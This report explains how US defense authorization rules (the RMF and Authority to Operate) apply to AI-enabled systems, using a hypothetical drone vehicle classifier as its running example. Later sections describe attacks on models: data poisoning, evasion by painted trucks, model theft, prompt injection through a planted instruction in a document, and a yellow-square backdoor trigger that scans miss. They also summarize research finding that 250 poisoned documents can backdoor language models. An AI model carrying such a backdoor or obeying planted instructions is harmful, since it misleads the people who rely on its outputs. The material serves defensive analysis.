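# Authorizing and Monitoring AI-Enabled Defense Systems: Limits of the Risk Management Framework and the Authority to Operate

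## What the Risk Management Framework and an Authority to Operate require

An Authority to Operate (ATO) is a signed decision in which a US government official, the authorizing official, accepts the cybersecurity risk of running a computer system. Every system in the Department of Defense needs one before it begins operating, including weapons and machines with no outside connection. The Risk Management Framework (RMF) is a seven-step federal procedure for choosing, checking, approving and monitoring a system's security safeguards. It leads to the ATO and continues after the ATO is signed. The administration has called the department the Department of War since September 2025, and the department's newer documents use that name.

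In an AI-enabled system, a model trained on data performs a function that the mission relies on. Developers collect labelled examples and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels well enough. A reviewer cannot find a line of code that sets out what a military truck looks like, as they could find a rule in hand-written software. New training data can also change the model's behavior even when the surrounding code stays the same. Engineers measure the model's accuracy by testing it on further examples, and the result holds only for conditions that resemble those examples.

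The running example is a hypothetical drone with a camera and a classifier, a model that labels each vehicle in view as military or civilian. In acceptance tests, which the government runs before taking delivery, the classifier labelled 92% of vehicles correctly, making 80 mistakes in every 1,000. Its developers retrain it every 30 days. In service, analysts can confirm the identity of five vehicles a day, so each version gathers about 150 confirmed labels before the next one replaces it.

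### The legal basis and the instruction in force

Congress imposes the underlying duty through the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which requires the head of each federal agency to protect the agency's information and systems in proportion to the harm a breach could cause, and to test those protections at least once a year. The act leaves the procedure to others, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory, supplied one in Special Publication 800-37. The second revision, published in December 2018, lays out the seven steps for the whole government.

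The Department of Defense makes that guideline binding on its own programs through DoD Instruction 8510.01, *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022). The instruction adopts NIST's process, makes NIST's publications the authoritative guidelines, and requires the department's RMF to satisfy FISMA. The one departure from civilian practice is that programs rate systems and select safeguards under Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for military and intelligence systems. The safeguards, which the framework calls controls, still come from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. Typical controls include access limits, logging and change records.

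In September 2025 the Department of War announced a five-phase scheme, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC), but the announcement did not cancel Instruction 8510.01. Press reports have still cast doubt on whether this chain holds. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the construct would replace the old system, and the department itself wrote of "the previous Risk Management Framework" in its announcement. The department regularly cancels an instruction by issuing a new one with a "Reissues and Cancels" line on the cover. The 2022 instruction has such a line for its 2014 predecessor, and so does the *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the department's current rulebook for writing instructions, for the edition it replaced. According to *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy*, an article from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, the CSRMC release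 consisted of only a two-page outline and a graphic, and a government shutdown delayed the implementation plan.

Documents from after the announcement treat the 2022 instruction as current. The Department of War's February 2026 manual on security testing during development, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation*, directs programs to carry out the RMF in accordance with Instruction 8510.01. The policy *Library* of the DoW chief information officer (CIO) still lists the instruction. Even the construct's own principles, in the DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets*, include better training for "RMF practitioners".

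The most useful evidence on whether 8510.01 has been replaced is the *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, maintained by CSIAC, a defense information center. Its entries run to 3 August 2026 and record many replaced policies, but no replacement for 8510.01. Unless it has been cancelled since then, the July 2022 instruction is still in force in December 2026, and the department has declared the construct as its direction but not yet turned it into a replacement instruction. Cancelling the instruction would leave FISMA in place, so any successor would have to meet the same statutory duties.

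### The seven steps

The framework has 47 tasks, each with a responsible role and an expected outcome. The first step, prepare, contains 18 of them and starts with organization-wide tasks. The head of the organization assigns the main roles and decides how much risk the organization will tolerate, and senior risk officials write a strategy for monitoring controls across all its systems. For the individual system, the authorizing official then sets the authorization boundary, which defines the hardware, software and data that one ATO will cover. The system owner, who is responsible for the system's security and upkeep, identifies the assets and kinds of information within that boundary, assesses the system's risks with its security officer, and registers the system.

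To categorize the system, the owner describes it in writing and judges, with the people responsible for its information, how much harm would follow if outsiders read the data (a loss of confidentiality), someone altered it (integrity), or users could not reach it (availability). Under Instruction 1253, each gets its own rating of low, moderate or high. The drone's owner might rate confidentiality as moderate, because pictures of a road lose their value within hours, and integrity as high, because an intruder who altered the classifier's output could cause an attack on the wrong vehicle. The authorizing official, or a designated representative, approves the ratings, and the owner records them in the security plan.

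In the select step, the ratings determine the starting set of controls. The owner tailors that set by adding or removing controls to suit the system's risks, and documents each change in the security plan. Some controls come from outside the program. For instance, the drone's owner can rely on an air base's guards and fences, which protect every computer on the base. In this step, long before the system goes into use, the owner must also write a strategy for monitoring it, and the authorizing official must approve the security plan. In the implement step, the owner puts the controls in place and corrects the plan wherever the finished system differs from it.

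In the assess step, a control assessor checks whether the controls work as intended. The authorizing official selects the assessor and decides how independent of the program the assessor must be. By default, the assessor is the chief information security officer of the military service or agency, who may delegate the role. The assessor writes an assessment plan for the authorizing official to approve, runs the tests, and reports findings and recommendations in a security assessment report, which also includes results from the developer's own tests and from government test events. The Department of War's manual requires developmental security testing before every RMF authorization decision. It calls for testers to use the tactics of likely attackers, and program managers must give the authorizing official all current results.

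The owner fixes the faults that can be fixed immediately. For the rest, the owner writes a plan of action and milestones, which lists each known weakness and its intended remedy. A typical entry also gives the person responsible, the resources needed and the due date. An entry for the drone might record that its ground station runs an operating system with a known flaw and that the supplier will deliver a patch in 90 days. The program manager oversees the work and its funding, and the authorizing official tracks progress.

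In the authorize step, the owner assembles the package that the authorizing official uses to make the decision. The security plan describes the system and its controls, the assessment report gives the test results, and the plan of action lists the problems not yet fixed. The authorizing official weighs the remaining risk against the mission's need for the system and signs a decision document, which completes the package. Another organization that wants to use the same system can ask for the package and accept the assessment without repeating it, which is called reciprocity.

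The Department of Defense requires an authorizing official to be a government employee or service member with expertise in the technology concerned. The official should preferably be a senior leader from the organization that owns the mission, so that the person who accepts the risk is also responsible for the mission. The official may delegate other tasks, but not the authorization decision. The expertise requirement matters for the drone because an official who has spent a career on networks may have little basis for judging a vehicle classifier.

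Monitoring, the seventh step, lasts until the owner retires the system. The program manager or owner tracks changes to the system and its environment, the assessor continues to test controls, and the authorizing official uses the results to decide whether the risk is still acceptable.

### What the official can decide

The instruction lists four decisions as examples. An interim authorization to test lets a program run the system for a limited time for testing, but not use it on missions. A full ATO permits operation. An ATO with conditions permits operation if the program observes stated limits or repairs stated weaknesses. For example, the drone's official might allow flights before the ground station's patch arrives, provided that the station stays off the wider network. A denial keeps the system out of service. If a system's risk is high or very high, the chief information officer of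 the service or agency must review the case and record agreement or disagreement before the authorizing official issues an ATO. The exact definitions are on the RMF Knowledge Service, a department website that requires official credentials, so outsiders cannot check how it distinguishes the decisions.

An ATO usually lasts three years at most. That limit comes from the 2014 edition of the instruction, which required the authorizing official to set an end date within three years of signing unless the system had a continuous monitoring program that met department policy. The 2022 edition drops the number, but three years remains the common expectation. If developers retrain the vehicle classifier every 30 days, the version in flight at the end of three years will be 36 versions removed from the one the assessor examined.

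An authorizing official may downgrade or revoke an authorization at any time before its end date if the risk warrants it. The program must also update its RMF work when the system is significantly modified, even if the authorization has not expired. The instruction again leaves the details of what counts as significant to the Knowledge Service.

### Monitoring in the written rules

The written RMF requires continuous monitoring, so it does not match the description in the Department of War's September 2025 announcement, which blamed the framework for relying on static checklists and promised to move away from "snapshot in time" assessments. Before anyone signs an ATO, officials must plan for continuous monitoring, once for the organization and once for the system. After the signature, the program must review and test the system at least once a year and keep the authorization package up to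 date. Monitoring also includes ongoing authorization, in which the official renews or changes the acceptance of risk as new results come in, without waiting for an end date. Continuous authorization builds on the same idea and lets a team release updates without a new decision for each one.

The complaint is fairer as a description of how the RMF is practiced. Magdalena LoGrande, a cybersecurity engineer at the contractor Sigma Defense, told AFCEA that the RMF was already moving in the construct's direction but had lacked "the teeth and the leadership buy-in", and that many people in the field still treat the ATO itself as the goal. The text permits that attitude because, beyond the annual minimum, the pace of monitoring depends largely on the strategy that the owner writes and the authorizing official approves. If a program did only the minimum, the classifier would be retrained about 12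 times between reviews.

A second gap concerns what is monitored, and more frequent checks would not close it. The RMF's tasks concern security monitoring, which repeatedly checks controls, configuration, vulnerabilities and signs of intrusion. Performance monitoring, which checks whether a model's outputs are still accurate enough for the mission, is a separate activity. The Department of Defense assigns user and functionality testing to a different instruction, 5000.89 on test and evaluation, and says the RMF will inform that testing but not replace it. This division is sensible for most software because a correct program that nobody has altered will usually keep giving correct results.

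A trained model can get worse without being altered if its inputs, or the relation between inputs and correct answers, change after deployment. This change is called drift. For example, snow can cover the roads and vehicles, so the drone's camera takes pictures unlike any in the training data. Or a militia can start fighting from civilian pickup trucks, so a picture that should have been labeled "civilian" in spring should be labeled "military" in autumn. If *x* is the picture and *y* is the correct label, snow changes the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), and the militia's use of pickup trucks changes *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label given the picture.

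The program must monitor changes in the "environment of operation", but the monitoring tasks tie that phrase to security and privacy risk. They don't require anyone to measure accuracy, even though a determined authorizing official could argue that snow is such a change. Suppose the classifier's accuracy falls from 92% to 75% in the first week of winter. The model file hasn't changed since the assessor examined it, the access logs show no intruder, and every patch is current. The system can pass every security check, and its ATO remains valid.

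## Deciding what the authorization covers

An ATO applies to everything inside the authorization boundary, so the drone's program must decide early whether the vehicle classifier is a separate system or part of a larger one. Version 2 of DoD's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) treats a model as part of a larger system. The computers that run the model need an ATO, while the model needs only a security assessment. The guide is advice on applying Instruction 8510.01, and the services and agencies may meet the instruction's requirements in their own way.

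### The infrastructure layer and the model

In the guide, the infrastructure layer is everything that hosts a model: the computers, storage, networks and supporting services. On the drone, this includes the onboard processor, operating system, radio link and ground station. The model is the trained classifier and the data behind it.

The infrastructure layer goes through all seven RMF steps and receives the ATO. The model goes through Assess Only, a procedure that checks a component's security without giving it its own ATO. In Instruction 8510.01, the Department of Defense exempts hardware, software and external services below the system level from the ATO requirement but still requires an assessment. Models go through a form of Assess Only called Assess and Incorporate, in which a team assesses the component and then incorporates it into a larger system that has its own authorization.

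While the infrastructure team works through the RMF, the classifier's developers collect evidence about the model. They record who supplied it, what data trained it and how it has changed, and they list its software components. They scan the code for known flaws, check that nobody has altered the files, and add the results of performance tests. They also recommend ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. All of this goes into the infrastructure's authorization package. The control assessor reviews the package, and the authorizing official makes a single decision about the whole system.

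DoD sets no universal standard for how much evidence is enough. It advises developers to agree with the authorizing official on what each checkpoint must confirm before a model moves to the next stage. The computers used for training also need an authorization, even though they stay on the ground. If the drone exchanges data with a system outside the boundary, such as an intelligence database, the owners of the two systems need a written agreement describing the connection. The agreement is partly meant to keep network defenders from mistaking the AI system's automated traffic for an intruder's.

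### Where the model runs

The model's path to approval is nearly the same wherever it runs. The main differences are in how the host gets approved. In the table below, an edge device is a computer that processes data close to the sensor that collects it.

| Host | How the host gets approval | Where the model's evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| On-premises server | Full RMF process | The server's package |
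| Cloud | Authorization under the department's cloud security requirements | The cloud infrastructure's package |
| Weapon system | Full RMF process, with added guidance for control systems and the directive on autonomy in weapons | The weapon system's package |
| Edge device | Its own ATO, or Assess Only as part of a larger system | The package that covers the device |

The drone could fall under two of these cases. Its onboard computer is an edge device, and if the drone carries weapons, the weapon rules also apply. If the program assessed the computer as a component of the drone, the evidence for the computer and the classifier goes into the drone's package. If the computer has its own ATO, the classifier's evidence goes into the computer's package.

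Cloud programs can build on earlier approvals. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses commercial cloud services for the whole government, and the department accepts its authorizations for systems that hold only public information. For nonpublic information, the provider must meet extra department requirements. The Defense Information Systems Agency can then issue a provisional authorization, which the mission's authorizing official may use as the basis for an ATO. In *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) warns that program managers and contractors often mistake a provisional authorization for blanket permission. The mission still needs its own ATO because an ATO also covers the people and procedures around the software.

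The guide's list of cases, which DoD describes as incomplete, does not include a commercial model that runs on its vendor's computers. On 31 August 2026, the department added two commercial models, Grok and ChatGPT, to GenAI.mil, a portal that already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing before it was approved for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The government can host a commercial model in a cloud it controls or send requests to the vendor's servers. It may never see the model's weights (its numerical parameters) or training data, especially if it uses the vendor's servers.

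A vendor-hosted model can still go through Assess Only, because Instruction 8510.01 includes external services among the things that need only an assessment, but the evidence can be difficult to get. Without the weights, an assessor cannot scan the file or confirm that it is the one the vendor tested, and without the training records, the assessor must take the vendor's word for where the data came from. The government can still test the model by sending it inputs and checking the outputs, but the results apply only to the version it tested, which the vendor could replace without any change on the government's side.

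A contract could close part of this gap by requiring the vendor to give notice before each change, keep a fixed version for military users and share its test results. Each program may have to work out such terms itself. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the department's policies did not require it to collect lessons from AI purchases, including useful contract terms on data rights and testing.

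### What categorization leaves out

When the owner rates the system for confidentiality, integrity and availability, the model's training data and outputs count as information that needs protection. The outputs can be more sensitive than the inputs. One picture of a road may reveal little, but a month of vehicle labels with times and places could show an enemy which units the drone is following. DoD therefore recommends that programs review a system's outputs at least at every reauthorization, and the authorizing official decides whether to change the ratings.

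Categorization also involves judgment about the mission. Carroll describes two cloud security levels, 4 and 5, that both cover sensitive but unclassified information. The stricter level 5 applies if the system counts as a "national security system", and commanders tend to regard their own systems as critical enough to qualify. Most programs prepare even their development environments for level 5, because moving up halfway through the process is more disruptive than starting there.

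None of these ratings measures whether the classifier is right. Suppose the drone photographs 1,000 vehicles and no enemy interferes. Confidentiality holds because nobody outside the unit sees the pictures. Integrity holds because the model file is identical to the one the assessor examined and every label reaches the ground station unaltered. Availability holds because the labels arrive within a second. At the accuracy measured in the acceptance tests, 80 of the labels are still wrong. Security controls protect a wrong label, such as "military" on a school bus, in the same way as a correct one.

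A higher integrity rating would add protection against tampering but leave the error rate at 8%. DoD recognizes that security failures can damage a model's judgment, and it lists bias and drift among the threats to models in use. If an enemy slips mislabeled pictures into the training data, for example, the resulting errors come from a loss of integrity, but snow can cause the same errors with no loss of integrity.

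### Who accepts the risk of a wrong label

DoD writes in the guide that "authorizing officials are not responsible for model performance". It adds that performance measurements should inform their risk decisions. The drone's authorizing official should therefore consider the 92% figure but is not responsible for deciding whether it is good enough for the mission.

This position fits the definition of cybersecurity risk in Instruction 8510.01, which covers losses and harm from a cyberattack or breach, since misidentifying a pickup truck involves neither. The instruction also describes authorization more broadly, as a judgment about risk to operations, individuals and the nation. An official who wanted to refuse a secure but inaccurate system could cite that wording, but the guide does not require the official to do so.

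For performance, DoD refers programs to guidance from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), the department's lead official for AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the CDAO provides the guidance on responsible use, and the services and agencies carry it out. Some of that guidance is optional. DoD's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, for example, describes its method for evaluating the wider risks of AI as voluntary. One of the CDAO's cybersecurity self-assessment questions, published by DoD, is which authorizing official will authorize deployment. This refers the program back to the official whom the tailoring guide excuses from responsibility for performance.

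The authorization package does not include a signed statement from the commander accepting an 8% error rate for a particular mission. Most plausibly, the commander or mission owner instead accepts the risk by choosing to use the system. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a Congressional Research Service paper on the size of the armed forces, notes that the department's strategy documents leave decisions with military leaders and authorized personnel. Officials may also weigh operational test results before they field a weapon.

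Without such a statement, a commander can accept the risk without knowing what it is. In summer 2025, GAO asked 10 defense organizations about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that four said their offices had not identified the operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs after deployment. GAO cautioned that so few cases cannot represent the whole department, which had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026.

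The Pentagon's AI oversight office, which could help them, had filled only three of its 10 positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Even a well-informed commander would have trouble judging the 92% figure. The Internet Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, argues that organizations have no accepted standards for how reliable AI must be in consequential defense uses.

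Congress has ordered more work on AI security, but that may not settle who accepts performance risk. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, part of the annual defense policy act, requires a policy on the cybersecurity and associated governance of AI, and lists threats such as model tampering and data leakage. According to Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, the same act requires cross-functional assessment teams. These teams could bring security and performance specialists together, but someone would still have to accept the risk they describe.

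### Arguments for and against the division

The main argument for separating the model from its infrastructure is that programs can reuse approvals. Carroll reports that an already authorized platform can satisfy more than 80% of the controls required for software designed to run on it. If each of the drone's 36 retrained classifiers needed its own ATO, assessors would examine the same radio link and ground station 36 times. DoD expects that adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorization, although the authorizing official makes the final decision.

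The division also lets specialists review the part they understand, with network assessors inspecting access controls and data scientists looking for gaps in the training images. Carroll argues that assessing a model requires knowledge that has nothing in common with the skills needed to complete an RMF package. In her hypothetical AI drone swarm case, the assessor asks for records that make no sense for a trained model, and the engineers spend weeks translating between the two fields. The division reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a control assessor must still review the combined package.

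The main argument against the division is that two parts that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together. Suppose a classifier at a ground station labels images from a drone's video, and the infrastructure team compresses that video more heavily to free up space on the radio link. The change creates no security flaw and leaves the model file unchanged, but the classifier now receives blurrier images than those in its tests and mistakes more trucks for armored vehicles. Both the infrastructure team and the model's developers did their jobs, but neither was responsible for checking how the classifier performs on the compressed video.

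DoD rules cover part of this problem. When administrators repair security flaws in the infrastructure during development, DoD tells data scientists to retest the model in case the repair has affected it. Instruction 8510.01 also bases a system's risk on the most severe threat to any of its components, so a secure network cannot offset a vulnerable model. The objection is therefore weak on security, because one official receives the evidence on both the infrastructure and the model and signs for the whole system.

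It is much more convincing for performance. Carroll finds that no single person owns the authorization process, because officials, program managers, contractors and shared-service providers each control a piece of it. She uses this division to explain delays, but it also makes it hard to say who should have caught the blurred pictures. Merging the two reviews would not solve this if the merged review still covered only security. A more direct remedy would be a second signature alongside the ATO, with which the mission owner accepts a stated error rate under stated conditions.

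### Reusing the model in another mission

Suppose one unit uses the drone's classifier on a road near the front, and a second unit wants to use it for patrols over a city. DoD encourages reciprocity for AI systems, but the second unit must check that the existing evidence meets the requirements and security objectives of the new use.

Much of the security evidence remains useful because the model's supplier, training data and scan results for an unchanged file are the same in both places. The second unit must examine what surrounds the model, including the new host, its outside connections and any controls that the first unit inherited from its base. It must also repeat the categorization, since the city patrols may collect more information about civilians, or commanders may use the labels for a more dangerous purpose.

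The accuracy figure needs the most care. Assume that the classifier labels 92% of military vehicles and 92% of civilian vehicles correctly, and let *m* be the share of vehicles that are military. The probability that a vehicle labeled "military" really is military is then

0.92*m* / (0.92*m* + 0.08(1 − *m*)).

On the road near the front, half the vehicles are military, so a vehicle labeled "military" has a 92% probability of being military. In the city, only 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are military. The classifier correctly identifies about 18 of them, but it also labels about 78 of the 980 civilian vehicles as military. The probability therefore falls to 19%, even though the model is unchanged and its overall accuracy is still 92%. In practice the accuracy could fall too, because city streets and delivery vans may look unlike anything in the training pictures. The second unit therefore needs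 tests with pictures from its own area, and it must decide again how many false alarms its analysts can check.

Even when the missions are similar, a second official may not accept the first one's work. In Carroll's drone-swarm case, an Army unit plans to use the system in much the same way as the Air Force. The Army's authorizing official prefers different controls and assessment methods and declines to issue an ATO, so the program manager builds a new package. However, if the department's central risk committee accepts a system's cybersecurity risk for the whole department, Instruction 8510.01 forbids the receiving organization to refuse to deploy it. For the city unit, that would settle the security question but would not show whether four in five of its "military" labels would be wrong.

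## Choosing and testing safeguards against attacks on AI models

An enemy can attack the drone's classifier without breaking into a computer. A militia could paint its trucks so that the classifier labels them as civilian vehicles, or publish mislabeled photographs where the developers look for training data. NIST wrote most of its controls for ordinary computer systems, so the drone's program office has to decide which of them also protect a model and find tests for attacks the controls don't cover.

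### Five kinds of attack

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a model through its training. DoD's tailoring guide lists three methods: adding false examples, changing existing examples or labels, and altering the training process. Access limits and change records make all three harder for someone who has to get into the training computers. The program can also require two people to approve each change, and keep earlier versions so developers can return to a clean one. These controls do little if the developers bring in the bad data themselves. Suppose a contractor buys 5,000 photographs of trucks, and 100 of them come from the militia with false labels. Nobody has broken in, and a record of the photographs' source will name the seller but won't show that the labels are wrong.

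Manipulated inputs, also known as evasion attacks, fool a model that is already in use. The militia changes the truck rather than the classifier, using paint or netting that pushes the model toward the wrong label. A sharp, complete picture of a painted truck passes input validation, which only checks that data has the expected form. Testing is more useful because, before approval, testers can photograph vehicles under many disguises and measure how often each one fools the classifier. Once the system is in use, an analyst or a thermal camera can catch some of the remaining errors. The militia can still invent new patterns after testing ends.

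Model theft can mean copying the file or imitating the model. Encryption protects the file on a stolen disk, but the drone's processor has to decrypt the model to run it, so someone who captures the drone may still be able to extract the model. A thief without the file can send a model thousands of inputs, record the outputs and train a substitute on them. This threatens an online service more than a drone that communicates only with its own ground station. Query limits and alerts on unusual account activity slow this down, though someone who spreads the queries over many accounts may avoid detection. A stolen copy also makes evasion easier, because the militia can test paint patterns on it in private.

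Other attacks use a model's outputs to learn about its training data. An attacker may be able to reconstruct training examples or work out whether a particular example was among them. If the drone's training pictures included a secret airfield, the enemy could learn that someone had photographed it, even without reconstructing a picture. Developers can leave out pictures that the model does not need, and operators can restrict who sees detailed outputs such as confidence scores. In a draft outline of AI safeguards, NIST (2026) also proposes differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single example has much influence on the result. The noise usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and it gives less protection to a fact that appears in hundreds of pictures.

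Prompt injection works on language models because they receive their instructions and the material they read as one stream of text. The vehicle classifier cannot follow written instructions, but the same unit might use a language model to summarize intelligence reports. An enemy could plant an instruction in a document to leave out any mention of a certain bridge. Filters catch familiar wordings but miss new ones. Least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its job requires, is more dependable. If the model cannot open other files or send messages, the planted instruction cannot make it leak those files, although it can still distort the summary.

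### Matching threats to controls in Appendix B

DoD takes its list of threats from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the nonprofit MITRE Corporation maintains. The entries come from real attacks and from demonstrations by security teams. In Appendix B of the guide, DoD groups the threats by phase of a system's life and gives a general remedy for each group. It then lists controls for each phase and marks whether each control applies to the infrastructure, the model or both.

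The row for design and acquisition contains one threat, in which an attacker compromises hardware, data, software or a model before the program receives it. DoD's remedy is to set standards and find trustworthy suppliers, with an accompanying list of 15 controls. Suppose the drone's developers start from a public image model and retrain it on military vehicles. Following the list, they would review the publisher, record the model's origin and check that the file is genuine, for instance by comparing its digital fingerprint with the publisher's. These steps would expose a file that someone had swapped on the way, but not a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off) if the publisher had unknowingly trained on poisoned pictures. DoD accepts this limit and, although it expects trust in the supply chain to deal with most such threats, still calls for testing in realistic,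 contested conditions.

The row for development covers poisoning, unauthorized access, faulty configuration and the theft of training data to build a substitute model. DoD tells programs to secure the training environment and to monitor training so that the model learns from the correct data. It then lists about 200 controls and enhancements without matching any of them to a particular threat, so the drone's team has to do that itself. Against poisoning, the team might choose two-person approval for changes to the training set, a log of every change and integrity checks on the stored pictures. Provenance, the record of where something came from, is on the design list but not on this one. The team should keep recording it if the developers add new pictures at each 30-day retraining.

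For systems in use, DoD groups 23 threats in one row and gives them all the same remedy, a combination of configuration control, identification, encryption, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. A team worried about theft through queries can quickly find relevant controls, such as watching accounts for unusual use. The controls available against painted trucks are input validation, which accepts the picture, and system monitoring, which helps only if someone has defined what a suspicious output looks like. Penetration testing, in which testers attack the system as an enemy would, is listed for development but not for systems in use. A program that followed the lists literally might never test the drone against new disguises after it enters service.

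DoD calls the appendix a reasonable starting point and leaves the selection to each program. It did not add the controls for models until the second version, in July 2025. The lists help a team find controls it has forgotten, but completing them is weak evidence that a program has dealt with a given threat, because a team could implement every listed control and still have no test for evasion.

### Why a scan can pass a model with a backdoor

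A vulnerability scanner looks for flaws that someone has already found and reported. It identifies the software and versions on a computer and compares them with a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). If the drone's image-processing library has a listed flaw, the scanner flags it and the team installs a patch.

A backdoor in the classifier is not on the list. Training has spread it across the model's numerical parameters, where it looks like everything else the model has learned. Suppose poisoned pictures have taught the classifier to label any vehicle with a yellow square on its roof as civilian. The scanner finds that the software is current and has no known flaws. The file passes the integrity check because the poisoning happened before the developers signed it. None of the 1,000 vehicles in the acceptance test has a yellow square, so the classifier makes its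 usual 80 mistakes and scores 92%.

Scanning is still worthwhile because an attacker can also hide ordinary malicious code in a model file that runs when a computer loads the file, and a code scanner has a fair chance of finding it. DoD describes scanning as only one element of risk management. Specialized tools can search a model for likely backdoor triggers, but finding none does not prove that the model has no backdoor.

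### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

One might hope that an attacker would need to control a noticeable share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption on language models. The team came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford. It trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on as many as 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and mixed malicious documents into the training data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when it met the trigger, according to TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?*

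As few as 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a model, whatever its size. Two of the researchers, Davies and Gal (2025), point out in a summary also titled *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. If an attack needed a fixed share of the data, one that took 250 documents on the smallest model would have taken more than 5,000 on the largest. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* puts the poisoned share at 0.00016%, or about 416,000 of 260 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

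Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behavior. Gibberish is also easy to notice, and an attacker who wanted a subtle change, such as one wrong fact in an intelligence summary, might need more documents or a different method. The experiment did not include image classifiers, so the figure of 250 documents does not estimate how many poisoned pictures an attack on the drone would need. The finding still gives the drone's program a reason to take poisoning seriously, even if outsiders supplied only a tiny percentage of the pictures.

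The finding also affects how much a spot check is worth. Suppose inspectors examine 8,000 randomly chosen items and would recognize a poisoned one if they saw it. If 250 of *N* items are poisoned, the chance that they find at least one is about

1 − (1 − 250/*N*)^8000.

The chance is 2% with 100 million items and 86% with one million. A military program with its own small dataset can therefore inspect its data far more effectively than the maker of a large language model, if the poisoned pictures look wrong to a trained inspector. A program that buys a commercial model may have no data to inspect.

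### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST began writing overlays for AI in 2025 and has not finished them. Each overlay adapts NIST's existing catalogue of controls to a particular kind of system. NIST renamed the project's web page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on 20 October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The project has five use cases: language-model assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the developers of AI. The drone's classifier belongs under predictive AI.

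The most recent draft on the project page is an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. In it, NIST planned to release the first two volumes for public comment by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources. As of October, the page listed neither of the first two volumes.

The outline is mostly explanation. None of its 11 worked examples changes the wording of a control. Each adds a discussion of how the control applies to AI, and the one on vulnerability scanning also suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals that depend on the risk. Some of the discussions would help the drone's team. NIST warns that a minor configuration change could significantly alter a model's behavior, and it extends the required analysis of each change to cover that behavior. It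 also expects organizations to set quality metrics and not deploy a model that doesn't meet them.

NIST's examples are more useful to an assessor than Appendix B, mainly because NIST links each one to numbered attacks in its own catalogue of threats to AI. The assessor can start from an attack and find the controls meant to counter it. The examples are less suited to military use because NIST assumes a system with moderate security ratings, while the drone's owner might rate integrity as high. The two sample applications are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants. Screening is closer to the drone's problem, because applicants can write résumés designed to mislead the model, but a successful deception is unlikely to cause deaths.

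### What Congress added in the fiscal 2026 defense act

Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on AI security by 16 June 2026, 180 days after the act's passage on 18 December 2025. The policy must address threats including prompt injection, model extraction, supply chain attacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The act's list of threats does not name evasion attacks on classifiers, though it is not exhaustive. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. A binding policy would be a real addition because the tailoring guide is only advice.

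Congress also ordered a review of the department's AI security practices and a report by 31 August 2026 on gaps, unauthorized AI software and commercial tools for protecting models. In early August, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, described the report as still to come. The department does not appear to have published the policy or the report by early December, though the section does not require it to.

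The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the department to write a security framework for companies that develop, store or host AI for it, and to make the framework binding through its purchasing rules. The framework must address data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats, and it covers model weights, training data and the software used to evaluate models. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems. This could help the drone's program if a contractor trains the classifier, because the contractor's computers may hold the data and weights long before the government receives them.

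The section sets no deadline for the framework, only for a status update after 180 days. It also requires the department to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Congress wanted the department to extend existing schemes, such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how well contractors protect defense information. The department suspended the second phase of that program in July 2026, four months before it was due to start. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reported that a task force was reviewing the program. The suspension does not repeal Section 1513, but it leaves the department without a settled certification program to extend.

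Section 1533 of the act calls for an assessment framework by June 2027 that includes performance standards and testing procedures as well as security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). For fiscal 2027, a House Armed Services subcommittee text proposes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department. Through such reports, the drone's program could learn that another unit had found a backdoor in the same public image model. A CVE scan would not reveal that backdoor.

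### Whether assessors can judge the evidence

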